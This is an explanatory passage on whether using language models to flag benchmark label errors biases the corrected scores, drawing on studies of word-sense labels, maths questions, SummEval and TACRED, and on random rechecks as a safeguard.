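Philippov and colleagues had a panel of models pick out suspicious labels in a test of word senses. Three lexicographers reviewed each flagged label independently, and a rule fixed in advance required two of them to agree. The same GPT-5.5 answers scored 85.4% on the oldest labels, 91.8% after an earlier team's revision and 95.6% after the lexicographers' review. The larger gain came from the earlier revision, which was made in 2022, before GPT-5.5 existed, and so could not have been fitted to it. Having current language models choose which labels to review therefore cannot explain most of the rise.

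Corrections made without a language model provide another check. Vendrow and colleagues compared their own verdicts on 100 maths questions with those of Gema and colleagues' experts, who had examined a random sample. The verdicts agreed on all but one question, where the expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries rated by crowdworkers and experts, avoids the selection problem in a different way. The experts had rated every summary for an earlier project, not just those on which a language model later disagreed with the crowd. Nahum and colleagues found that when GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash together differed from the crowd by more than one point on the five-point scale, the experts' ratings were usually closer to the models'.

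The most direct safeguard is to recheck a random sample of the items where the model agrees with the gold label. Philippov and colleagues mention that an earlier audit of TACRED, a dataset of relations between named people and organisations, included such a sample. In the TRUE experiment, checking 100 of the 458 unchecked items would have been enough to distinguish an error rate near zero from one of 10%.
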